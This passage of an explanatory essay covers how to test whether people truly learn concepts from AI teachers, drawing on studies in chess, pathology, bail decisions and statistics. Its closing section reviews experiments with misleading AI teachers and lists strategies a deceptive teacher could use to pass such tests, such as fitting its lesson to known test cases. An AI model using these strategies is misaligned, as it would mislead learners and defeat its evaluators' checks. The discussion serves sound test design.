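### What this means for tests with people

Human experts also bring prior knowledge to a test. Suppose a medical AI agrees with ordinary expert judgment on 90 of 100 cases. Doctors who learn nothing from it can still score 90 percent by relying on their usual judgment, while doctors who learn its concept perfectly score 100 percent. Doctors who score 92 percent have therefore gained only 2 of the 10 points that learning the concept could add.

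The tester should measure how well learners can predict the teacher before they see any of its verdicts. The four grandmasters had such a baseline, but the Monza pathologists did not. A baseline taken after learners have studied examples measures something different, because they may already have learned from the verdicts.

Over-sampling cases where the AI departs from the obvious answer also helps. If these make up half of the 100 cases, doctors who rely on their usual judgment score 50 percent, while those who have learned the concept still score 100. The other half should be ordinary cases, so that doctors can't do well just by expecting surprises, as they could on the grandmasters' test. The overall score doesn't show how often a doctor would agree with the AI in practice. A doctor who gets 95 percent of the ordinary cases and 60 percent of the surprising ones right would agree with it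 91.5 percent of the time on the original mix, where 10 percent of cases are surprising (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6).

Poché and colleagues used the true label as the obvious answer, but their stand-ins shared many of the classifiers' errors. For a human test, it would be better to use the answers that similar experts give without the lesson.

A control group could test whether an explanation only reveals what the labels mean. Suppose an AI sorts tumours into "type A" and "type B", and doctors study a long explanation of the difference. The control group would see the same examples but be told only that type A tumours are more dangerous. If both groups predict the AI's labels equally well, the explanation has probably taught the doctors only what the labels mean.

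When a model stands in for a human learner, the faults it reveals in a test are more likely to carry over to people than the size of its gains. If an explanation gives away a hidden label, a person who can read the explanation can use the label too. If the model can answer most of the questions without the lesson, an expert with similar knowledge may be able to as well. Running the test on a model first is an easy way to find such questions, although it may miss some that experts can answer using knowledge the model lacks.

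In Hong and Roth's January study, language models standing in for people improved far more than the people did, though some of the difference came from the scoring. A model can reread an explanation as it answers and does not get tired, while a person may forget the explanation or trust it too much. Agreement between stand-in models offers little reassurance because they could share the same weaknesses. In Poché and colleagues' study, three of the four made the same predictions about 85 percent of the time. Those models had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use explanations better, but they might also know more of the answers in advance.

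## What a passed test establishes and what it leaves open

A pass means something different in each of the four cases, depending on who the learners were, how the researchers marked their answers, and whether anyone took the same test without the lesson.

| Case | Learners | Answer key | Comparison group | Test cases from a new source? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Students and online workers | Known correct answers, which the machine's rules also gave | People who saw only the examples | No, except in the circuit trial | Some people can learn to use a short rule |
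| Chess | Four grandmasters | AlphaZero's moves | None | No | Weak evidence that they learned the concepts |
| Colon cancer | Two pathologists | Patients' survival | None | Yes, a hospital in another country | The feature goes with earlier death |
| Language models | Students and other models | The model's own outputs | Usually the same learners without the explanation | No | Explanations help models predict, mostly by teaching the task |

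None of these studies strongly supports both the claim that the concept is real and the claim that the learners understood it. Better versions could support both, but even a perfect score on a well-designed test would leave some questions open.

### Prediction and fit

Suppose two researchers have the same data and propose the same theory. One built the theory to fit all the data. The other built it from half the data and then correctly predicted the rest. Many people still feel that the second researcher has better support for it.

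Philosophers call fitting a theory to known data *accommodation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Peirce and Popper among its supporters. He also imagines someone who writes down the results of 99 coin tosses in advance and gets them all right. We would trust that person's guess about the next toss, but we would have no reason to trust a guess from someone who wrote down the same 99 results after seeing them.

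*State of the field*, a survey of the debate, discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. Most people would consider this seriously dishonest, which makes sense if a prediction is worth more than a good fit.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that successful prediction counts in a theory's favour because it guards against overfitting, which means matching the accidents of a particular data set. As *Model Selection* explains, a more complicated theory can always fit a given data set better, because it can follow the random noise. A researcher who had all the data may have overfitted without realising it. One who used half the data to predict the other half probably didn't, because the noise in one half can't be used to predict the noise in the other. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation,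 or fitting a theory to data already known, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

Others, including John Maynard Keynes, have replied that only the content of the evidence matters. Probability theory seems to support them:

```
odds that a concept is real, after a result
    = odds before × P(result | real) / P(result | not real)
```

The formula does not include the date of the result or the order in which people had their ideas. But the probability of getting the result if the concept is not real does depend on how the researchers chose the concept. The colon-cancer researchers picked their feature from 200 groups of tumour patches, so one of the groups could have looked good in the original data by luck, as could one of the 14 hypotheses about the retina. The chosen feature is much less likely to look good by luck again in new patients, so finding the same link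 in them would be much stronger evidence.

Both sides can therefore accept that the patients in Monza provided a better test than the patients in Graz. Held-out cases can also come from an old archive, as long as nobody used them to choose the concept or design the lesson.

The same reasoning applies to learners. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, point out that people comparing a few examples can find many differences unrelated to the answer. Suppose a mushroom has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each of which matches the correct verdict half the time. About 31 of them will match every verdict after five photographs, and about one will after ten. A forager who relies on one of these features will do badly on new photographs.

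Overfitting would be hard to spot just from how complicated the teacher is. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. An enormous neural network may have a sound concept, and we can find out only by testing it on new cases.

### Why no set of cases is enough

Even a perfect score does not settle how a learner will judge cases outside the test. Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to cover green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before it. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined later will be green, and the second predicts that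 they will be blue.

A tester can replace the date with anything all the test cases share. If every photograph shows a mushroom picked in autumn, foragers could get all of them right with the rule "forked gills mean poison in autumn and safety in spring."

The number of such rules is huge. If there are *N* possible cases and the test covers *n* of them, then 2^(*N* − *n*) ways of sorting the cases agree with the teacher on the whole test, but only one of them agrees with the teacher on all *N* cases. With 100 possible mushrooms and 40 on the test, 2⁶⁰ ways of sorting them would pass, or about a billion billion.

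Almost nobody would come up with the autumn rule, and testers rely on this whenever they generalise from a score. This assumption is reasonable for people learning familiar concepts, but it comes from what we know about the learners, not from the test. It is less safe when the teacher is a neural network, because the network's concept might change in spring in a way that no person would expect.

### Shortcuts that survive new cases

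Testing on new cases quickly rules out features that match the answers by accident. But if a shortcut matches the right answer in every case from a given source, testing on more cases from that source won't rule it out.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. In many training collections, the images of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that this "worst-case confounding" allows a system to learn to recognise data sets instead of disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers built hundreds of versions of a typical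 model and found that performance fell on new data sets. The models were relying on differences in how the images were taken.

In an extreme case, hospital A supplies 1,000 images of infected patients and hospital B supplies 1,000 images of uninfected patients. A model that only recognises the hospital will get every held-out image from A and B right. At hospital C, where half the patients are infected, it might label every image the same way and get 50 percent right. Radiologists who learned this "concept" from the model could also pass the test on images from A and B.

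A second problem is that models can do equally well on the test and still disagree on other cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently in use.

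One of their illustrations is the standard model of an epidemic. Infections at first grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people an infectious person infects each day and *D* is how many days that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.4 and *D* = 5. The two versions fit the first weeks, and would predict held-out days from those weeks, equally well. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infectious in the first version and about 15 percent in the second.

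These studies are from 2020 and 2021, but newer work has found similar problems, such as the chess network's far worse play from shuffled starting positions (2025) and explanations that help stand-in learners by revealing hidden category names (2026).

Taking test cases from a new source, as the Monza study did, exposes a shortcut only if the new source lacks it. If obesity causes both fatty tumour tissue and early death in Austria, it probably does so in Italy too. Researchers could also retrain the teacher several times from different random starting points and extract the concept from each copy. If equally accurate copies produce different concepts, a high score for one concept does not show that it is the right one.

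### Sorting, stating, applying and knowing the limits

Someone who has learned a concept might be able to sort cases correctly, state the rule, apply it in a new setting, and recognise where it fails, but a learner can have some of these abilities without the others. One forager might sort mushrooms well without being able to explain how, while another might recite the rule about forked gills but fail to see the fork in a real mushroom. The grandmasters' test measured whether they found AlphaZero's moves and did not require them to state the idea behind each concept.

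Being able to state a rule helps people extend it. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of finding that skin colour affects whether judges jail people. Anyone who hears this can ask whether skin colour also affects police decisions, and whether the effect is weaker at night, when officers can't see it as well. Someone who can only sort defendants into likely and unlikely to be jailed has no stated rule to build these questions on.

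Psychologists call applying a concept in a new setting *transfer*. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers find little evidence of it, others see it everywhere, and others doubt that the concept is workable. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), argue that a century of research made little progress on "far" transfer, between very different settings, because studies that claimed to measure it measured different things.

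Their framework has nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance researchers look for, and how much the learner has to remember. The other six concern the setting, which can differ in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation and form (such as written or spoken).

The grandmasters' lesson and test were nearly identical on most of these dimensions, since both used chess puzzles with the same purpose and form. The pathologists went from example images to glass slides under a microscope, but the subject and their professional role stayed the same. The circuit trial changed the subject, to water pipes and ordered lists, and found no significant difference between the groups. Anyone reporting that a concept "transferred" should therefore say which of these dimensions changed.

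To learn whether people know where a concept fails, a tester needs *divergent cases*, where the concept as taught gives a wrong answer. These can arise by accident or because a deceptive teacher planned them. People lose marks for spotting them if the test is scored against the teacher's answers, so the tester needs to score it against actual outcomes.

### When a test made for people misleads

School exams, like the mushroom test, cover only a few of the possible questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams usually work anyway because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

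They write *f* for an interpretation of a concept, which marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* *S* is a smallest set of questions for which this is true:

```
if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*
```

A person who answers every question in a keystone set correctly must have the right concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce the same answers. Grue-like interpretations don't undermine this inference if people don't hold them. But a language model might misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. It could then answer the whole set correctly and still have the wrong concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call *potemkin understanding*.

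"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. Their average "potemkin rate", a measure of these failures, was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for writing new examples and editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to produce words that rhymed.

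The classification score of 0.55 means that the models got only about 27 percent wrong, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. They did not test a comparison group of people on the tasks. They argue from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make these errors, but an ordinary person who can define the sunk-cost fallacy might still miss it in a Reddit post. The models, which include Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

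When the researchers required correct answers to several classification questions as well as a correct definition, the models did only slightly better on ten further questions. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on another sample, but they are concerned that the score may not predict how well it does at anything else.

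One reason to be careful about using models as stand-ins for human learners is that a model may pass a test after a lesson in a way no person would. A test that catches human misunderstandings may also miss the model's.

The argument also raises a problem for human learners. Poetry teachers have taught enough students to know how they misunderstand haikus. Nobody has watched hundreds of people misunderstand a concept from AlphaZero, so nobody knows which questions belong in that concept's keystone set. Researchers could start by running a small trial, asking learners to explain their wrong answers, and writing new questions that distinguish those misunderstandings from the concept itself.

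### Is reliable prediction all there is?

Some people would say these distinctions go too far, and that someone who can reliably predict new cases understands the concept. Muggleton and colleagues took roughly this view in the logic trials when they measured comprehension by accuracy on new cases.

There is a good argument for equating understanding a concept with predicting correctly how it applies. Suppose two pathologists give the same answer about every slide, including altered slides and slides from other hospitals. If someone claims that only one of them really understands the feature, it's hard to see what evidence could support the claim or what difference it would make. *Instrumentalists* in the philosophy of science similarly treat theories as tools for prediction.

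Suppose one pathologist knows only that tumour beside fat is associated with early death, while another also knows that the fat feeds the tumour (if that turns out to be the mechanism). They might score every slide in Monza identically. But if a new drug cut off the tumour's supply from fat, only the second would expect the feature to stop predicting death.

An instrumentalist can reply that this is just another prediction, and that the first pathologist was never fully reliable. That seems right, but the instrumentalist then needs a much broader test than those in the table, with new settings, altered cases and cases where the concept fails. The two sides may still disagree about what understanding is, but they would want the same evidence. If a hospital only wants to rank patients much like those in Monza, reliable prediction for such patients may be enough.

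### Checking a concept against both answer keys

Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of bail decisions comes close to testing both claims. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from the defendant's mug shot alone. The network learned about the judges' behaviour, and the study does not claim that a face reveals whether someone will commit a crime.

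The network's predictions were far from perfect but better than people's. People who were shown two real mug shots and asked which defendant the judge had jailed were right 51.4 percent of the time. Real faces differ in so many ways that people struggle to see which difference matters, so the researchers used a second network to alter synthetic faces gradually, changing what affected the predicted risk of jail and as little else as possible. In one pair, the predicted risk was 13 percent for one face and 41 percent for the other.

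The learners were 54 online participants who each saw 50 of these pairs. For each pair, they guessed which face the network rated as more likely to go to jail, then saw the right answer. They started out not much better than chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs. This was a teacher-scored test, with the early guesses as a rough baseline. The test was easier than judging real faces, so the 67 percent does not measure how well the learners could predict the network on ordinary mug shots.

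The researchers then asked the learners what differed between the faces. Nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person was. To find a second feature, they retrained the network on defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, made new pairs, and showed them to 52 other people. About 22 percent of the comments mentioned a heavier or fuller face.

Next, the researchers checked the features on real mug shots. Separate groups of participants rated the photographs for grooming and for heaviness of face, on nine-point scales, and the researchers compared the ratings with both answer keys:

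| Feature (one standard deviation higher) | Change in the network's predicted risk | Change in the judges' actual rate of jailing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 percentage points | −2.0 percentage points |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 percentage points | −2.8 percentage points |

The link between the features and the network's predictions is evidence that the learners had noticed something the network was using. The link with the judges' decisions is evidence that the features also matter outside the network. If a feature matched only the network's predictions, the learners would have correctly identified one of the network's mistakes. If it matched only the judges' decisions, they would have found something useful that they had not learned from the network.

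Another strength is that independent participants named the features and other people rated them. If the researchers had studied the altered faces themselves, they might have seen what they expected to see.

The evidence is weaker for grooming than for heavy faces. After adjustment for the other facial features, demographics and people's own guesses, grooming's link with the judges' decisions was about half as large and significant only at the 10 percent level. The two features together explained only 0.6 percent of the variation in the judges' decisions. With all the previously known features added, they explained about 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network had learned remained unexplained.

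A passed test does not prove that grooming or a heavy face causes judges to decide differently. Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly altered faces and showed them to online participants who played the judge. The participants were more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This supports a causal effect, but the participants were not judges and their decisions did not send anyone to jail.

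The method also depends on people being able to name what they see. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that it cannot produce entirely new concepts that people do not yet understand. If an AI had such a concept, researchers could still use the comparison with both answer keys but would need another way to teach the concept.

### What a failed test shows

Learners may fail the test because the concept is false, the lesson is poor, or they are not ready for it. The failure alone does not show which of these caused it.

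Suppose that before an outcome-scored test, there is an 80 percent chance that the concept is real, an 80 percent chance that the lesson conveys it, and an 80 percent chance that the learners can grasp it. If these are independent and the learners pass only when all three are true, they will fail 49 percent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the concept is not real rises from 20 percent to 41 percent (0.2 / 0.488). That is a good reason for doubt, but the concept is still more likely to be real than not. If new learners given a new lesson also fail, the chance that the concept is not real rises to about 66 percent.

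Researchers have better ways to find out why learners scored poorly than repeating the whole test. To learn whether the concept is false, they can check the teacher's verdicts directly against what happened. If the verdicts are accurate, they can try a different lesson on similar people, or the same lesson on people with more background. In the noughts-and-crosses trial, for instance, the three-move rule was correct, so the fall in scores must have come from the lesson or the learners.

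A teacher-scored test needs a different interpretation, because people can learn a false concept perfectly well. A failure may mean that the explanation does not match what the teacher does, or that the extracted "concept" is not a single idea. The latter might explain why a grandmaster found one of AlphaZero's two pawn moves and missed the other.

Wrong answers may also show what learners took from the lesson. If learners make the same mistakes, like students who all write haikus with eight syllables in the middle line, they have probably learned the same wrong rule, and the lesson is the first place to look for the cause. If their mistakes have nothing in common, they may not have learned a rule.

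## How many cases and how much expert time the test needs

Learners can also fail a test because it has too few cases to detect what they learned. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of missing the effect. They also choose a *significance level*, usually 5 percent, which is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none. These conventions treat a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed effect, as Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*.

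### Calculating the number of cases

Gan gives a formula for comparing accuracy in two conditions, such as before and after a lesson. With 80 percent power and 5 percent significance, it becomes:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here *n* is the number of cases in each condition, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies the researchers expect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms *p*(1 − *p*) measure how much a single right-or-wrong answer varies by chance.

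The four grandmasters' scores rose from 25 to 47 percent. With those scores, the part in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.2491, or 0.4366, and the squared difference is 0.0484. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4366 / 0.0484, or about 71 puzzles in each condition. The grandmasters had 52 puzzles before the lesson and 51 after it.

The expected accuracies are guesses, and overestimating the rise in accuracy makes a study too small. If the true rise were only from 25 to 36 percent, the study would need about 270 puzzles per condition. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that halving the effect quadruples the number of cases needed.

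Fewer cases are enough when the researchers already know one of the accuracies. If half the mushrooms in a test are poisonous, the team knows without measuring that guessing gets 50 percent right. It needs about 30 photographs to tell a forager who is right 75 percent of the time from one who is guessing. It could require at least 21 correct answers. A guesser would get at least 21 or at most 9 right about 4 percent of the time, while a forager with 75 percent accuracy would reach 21 about 80 percent of the time. But this shows only that the forager does better than guessing, which may have been true before the lesson. To compare 75 percent with a measured baseline of 50 percent, the team would need about 55 photographs in each condition.

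A good control group also makes the effect smaller and therefore harder to detect. In the mushroom example, the foragers who heard the explanation improved from 21 to 36 out of 40, and by the formula, detecting that improvement takes only about 19 answers per condition. The control group reached 27, and detecting the difference between 27 and 36 takes about 48 answers per group.

### Why one person's answers count for less

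These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Gan warns that clustered data, such as many answers from one person, reduce the effective sample size. Twelve answers from one expert are weaker evidence about experts in general than one answer from each of twelve experts, because how well that one expert learns affects all twelve answers.

Statisticians often estimate the loss like this:

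```
effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
```

Each person gives *m* answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If chess experts solve 12 puzzles each and ρ is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the divisor is 2.1, so a group needs 149 answers to match 71 independent ones. That takes 13 experts instead of six. A control group of the same size brings the total to 26, more than six times the number in the AlphaZero study.

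When researchers want to draw conclusions about people other than those tested, giving each expert more puzzles soon adds little. With ρ at 0.1, a hundred answers from one person are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of answers from that person is worth more than ten. This discount doesn't apply if the question is only whether that particular person learned the concept.

Testing the same people before and after a lesson accounts for differences in their starting skill, but not for differences in how much they learn. One grandmaster solved five more puzzles after the lesson and another solved only one more, and four people are too few to show the typical gain.

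Puzzles from the same concept are also related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent puzzles. Seventy-one puzzles about one concept could show that people can learn that concept, but would provide little evidence about whether the extraction method usually finds teachable ones. Schut and colleagues spread their puzzles over 13 concepts, which provides broader evidence about the method but weak evidence about any single concept. At ten minutes per puzzle, testing one player on one concept with 71 puzzles before the lesson and 71 after it would take almost 24 hours.

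A control group needs additional experts because experts can't unlearn what they were taught. Teaching each expert only some of the concepts avoids the need for more experts, but it leaves fewer puzzles for each comparison. It also hides any benefit that carries over from the taught concepts to the others.

### What the two main studies cost

Schut and colleagues limited the number of puzzles to avoid overburdening the players. Each grandmaster saw 24 to 32 different puzzles, or 36 to 48 counting the first set again, which they revisited with AlphaZero's solutions. The time budgets in the preprint add up to five hours per player, so the study used about 20 hours of grandmasters' time to collect 103 scored answers. At the same rate, 26 players would need 130 hours.

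The colon-cancer study needed many patients but only two pathologists. L'Imperio and colleagues started with 371 consecutive cases and excluded 113, mostly because they were at the wrong stage of disease. That left 258 cases, and their power calculation required at least 250.

In survival studies, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients, since someone who is still alive at the end reveals less about who dies early. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

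```
deaths needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [q(1 − q) × (ln HR)²]
```

Here *q* is the share of patients with the feature, HR is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. In Monza, 94 of the 258 patients had the feature, so *q* was 0.36. Detecting the hazard ratio of 2.5 that the researchers planned for would take about 41 deaths, and detecting the 1.55 they found would take about 177. The study had 123 deaths from any cause. At the same death rate, 177 deaths would require about 370 patients, or about 1,270 if only deaths from the cancer counted.

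If the true effects are as large as the estimates, repeating either study at its original size would give a significant result only about two times in three. The chess figure also assumes that the puzzles are independent. The real chances are probably lower, because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. A failed replication of that size would therefore be weak evidence against either concept.

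Small studies are still useful if other researchers can add to them. Hickey and colleagues mention combining small trials in a meta-analysis, which requires full reporting of how each one was done. For teaching studies, it would help if several teams taught the same concept.

### Waiting for the outcome

The pathologists in Monza scored slides of tumours from 2013 to 2015, and the hospital already had records of deaths up to December 2021. Among the patients who died, the mean time to death was 61 months. The scoring took less than three months, between December 2021 and February 2022. The same test with new patients would have taken about nine years.

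Archives hold only what someone recorded. L'Imperio and colleagues had no result for mismatch repair, a molecular property of tumours, for 173 of the 258 patients, so they could not properly check whether it explained the feature's link with survival. Treatments may also have changed since the patients were in hospital. If an AI system learned from the same archive, its concept may fit those patients better than it fits new ones.

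New cases avoid that last problem because the answers do not exist yet, but the wait for them can be very long. Hickey and colleagues describe a trial that began in 2004 to compare ten-year survival after two kinds of heart bypass surgery. The researchers expected 25 percent of patients to die in one group and 20 percent in the other, so they needed 2,928 patients for 90 percent power. They enrolled 3,102, but 16.4 percent of those assigned to one of the operations did not receive it, and the researchers lost track of several patients. A ten-year test of an AI's concept would have similar problems, and the AI's developers would probably have replaced it long before the results arrived.

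### Plans with no comparable past cases

Some advice has no archive of past cases. Suppose an AI system proposes reorganising a country's electricity grid in a way that no country has tried. Experts study its reasoning and predict whether the plan will work. They have only one case to predict, and waiting longer wouldn't give them more. People who understood nothing could guess the result correctly half the time.

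Researchers can get answers sooner by measuring short-term outcomes, such as the number of power cuts in the first year, but then they are no longer testing long-term results. A plan that saves money by neglecting maintenance may look excellent in its first year and fail in its tenth. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they measure a more common outcome to get enough events. In Monza, counting deaths from any cause gave more events, but some of those deaths may have been unrelated to the tumour.

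A simulation can supply thousands of cases. The experts could predict how the grid will respond to a heatwave or a broken power line, then run the simulation to check. This works best where people know the rules completely, as in chess. A simulation of the grid needs assumptions about how companies set prices and how households respond, so a prediction can match the simulation while both are wrong about what would happen in the country. If the AI system built the simulator, the test is close to one scored by the teacher.

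The experts can also break the plan into claims and check each one separately. One claim might be that factories will move work to the night if electricity is 30 percent cheaper then. Another might be that a certain type of battery will last ten years. There may be plenty of past cases for checking both. But the plan can fail even if every claim is true, for example because the factories and the batteries both draw power at night and overload the lines. And if a plan depends on ten independent claims that are each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

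### How a test set wears out

A team will rarely get its lesson right the first time, so it will want to test the lesson, improve it and test it again. If the team reuses the same held-out cases, the scores become less trustworthy with each round.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a mushroom lesson, each on a different forager, and every version leads to a true accuracy of 60 percent. On a test of 40 photographs, the best of the 20 scores will be about 30 correct, or 75 percent, even if each version is tested on new photographs.

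Reusing the photographs adds a problem that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls adaptive dependence. The team notices which photographs the foragers got wrong and rewrites the lesson to deal with them. The new lesson then fits the test, even though nobody has shown a forager the answers.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large the effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and held out half of the cases. They then looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, its true accuracy was 50 percent, but it scored over 63 percent on the held-out half.

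Each chosen measurement leaned towards the right label by only about 0.015 standard deviations, and only by luck. The sum of 500 of them leans by about 0.34 of its own standard deviation, which is enough to label 63 percent of cases correctly. The held-out cases had been used to choose the measurements, so they were no longer a fair test of the classifier.

Using new cases for every question would solve this, but the number of cases needed would then grow in proportion to the number of questions, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. Their alternative, Thresholdout, limits what each test reveals. For a lesson, it would compare the learners' score on practice cases with their score on the held-out ones. If the two are close, the team learns only that the practice score holds up. If they are far apart, the team gets the held-out score with some random noise added,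 and this uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the team needs new cases.

Sun and colleagues go further and reveal only whether a change passed. Over 200 rounds in their experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest. All the changes their method accepted were real improvements, while up to 20.7 percent of those accepted by other methods were not. Their final programs were almost as good as the best from any other method.

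Their method also requires stronger evidence in later rounds. With an overall error rate of 5 percent and one new version per round, the first comparison is allowed an error rate of 0.0125. By the fifth round, if the team has accepted two earlier versions, the allowed rate is about 0.00002. Detecting the grandmasters' rise from 25 to 47 percent at that level would take roughly 220 puzzles per condition instead of 71.

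Neither method suits a small test with experts. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 held-out cases, and Sun and colleagues used between 2,000 and 10,000. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout treated scores within four percentage points as close. A score of 47 percent on 71 puzzles has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Ordinary reuse of a test set often does less damage than these experiments might suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses research that found lower accuracy on newly collected test sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting.

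They warn that detailed feedback can remove this protection. In their simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker saw either an overall score or results for several separate tasks. The attacker came first on the reused test but not on held-out data in an average of 49 percent of trials with the overall score and 95 percent with separate results. The attacks used thousands of submissions, far more than a teaching team would make. But a team that reads every wrong answer gets very detailed feedback, and its test set is much smaller.

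For a test with experts, the simplest protection is to divide the held-out cases before teaching begins. The team can use one part to improve the lesson and keep the other sealed for a single final test. To have 71 puzzles in each condition of the final test, the chess researchers would have needed more puzzles for the trial versions. They would also have needed new players for each version, since someone who has studied one lesson is no longer new to the material in the next. Stand-in learners can take some of the early trials, but the final test should use people who have seen none of the earlier versions.

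## How a deceptive teacher could pass, and the defences

A deceptive AI teacher could choose falsehoods that the test is unlikely to reveal. Experiments with misleading teachers have so far used much cruder deception.

### Experiments with misleading teachers

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested whether one language model, the teacher, could make another, the student, worse at answering questions. The student answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and got 58.5 percent right without help. The teacher was allowed to explain only some of the questions. It estimated in advance how much each explanation would raise or lower the student's confidence in the right answer.

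The student scored 71.2 percent when the teacher explained the 60 percent of questions where it expected to help most, and 50.8 percent, about what guessing would give, when it explained the 60 percent where it expected to help least. The teacher wrote its explanations the same way both times, so the 20-point difference came from its choice of questions. A test that used the student's score without the teacher as a baseline would catch the harmful version, because the student scored below that baseline.

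In a second experiment, more worrying for testers, the teacher learned from explanations that the researchers had deliberately falsified, such as one claiming that strawberries grow high up on a tree. With 60 percent of the questions explained, the student scored 68.7 percent, which was 2.5 points lower than with honest explanations but 10 points higher than without help. A tester who compared the score only with the student's score without help would conclude that the teacher was doing a good job. By the formula for comparing two accuracies, detecting a gap of 2.5 points takes about 5,400 questions in each condition.

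Saha and colleagues used small models that are now old, and current ones would probably deceive more skilfully. The student also had the explanations while it answered, so these were not tests on held-out cases. In another of their experiments, the student studied ten explained examples and then answered new questions alone. It scored 61.6 percent, compared with 57.9 percent after ten examples without explanations. But that experiment used only honest teachers.

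Misleading explanations can harm people too. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none while they answered exam-style questions. According to EndoAI (2026), a medical news site, the misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion. They significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, even though students who saw no explanations scored only 21 percent, which is close to guessing if each question had five options. Correct explanations did not significantly raise accuracy.

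People may not notice that a teacher is misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments in which language models changed people's beliefs by arguing for or against conspiracy theories. People who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against one. Later corrections reversed the change in belief. The MIT Media Lab found that deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they had no logical connection to the claim. It also found that people who felt confident in their own knowledge were sometimes more influenced by misleading reasoning, so experts may not reliably recognise a false lesson.

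Warnings about an AI's errors may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias students picked up while classifying pictures of tissue samples. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes a trial of an AI "peer" for physics with 165 students. The researchers told those who used it that it could get up to 40 percent of questions wrong. These students still scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the final test than the comparison group, so a large average gain is compatible with a teacher that is often wrong.

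None of these teachers was trying to pass a test. One that was could use any of four strategies:

- teach a concept that is wrong only in rare or untested cases
- teach a true concept but leave out the consequence that matters
- find out which cases are on the test and make the concept work for those
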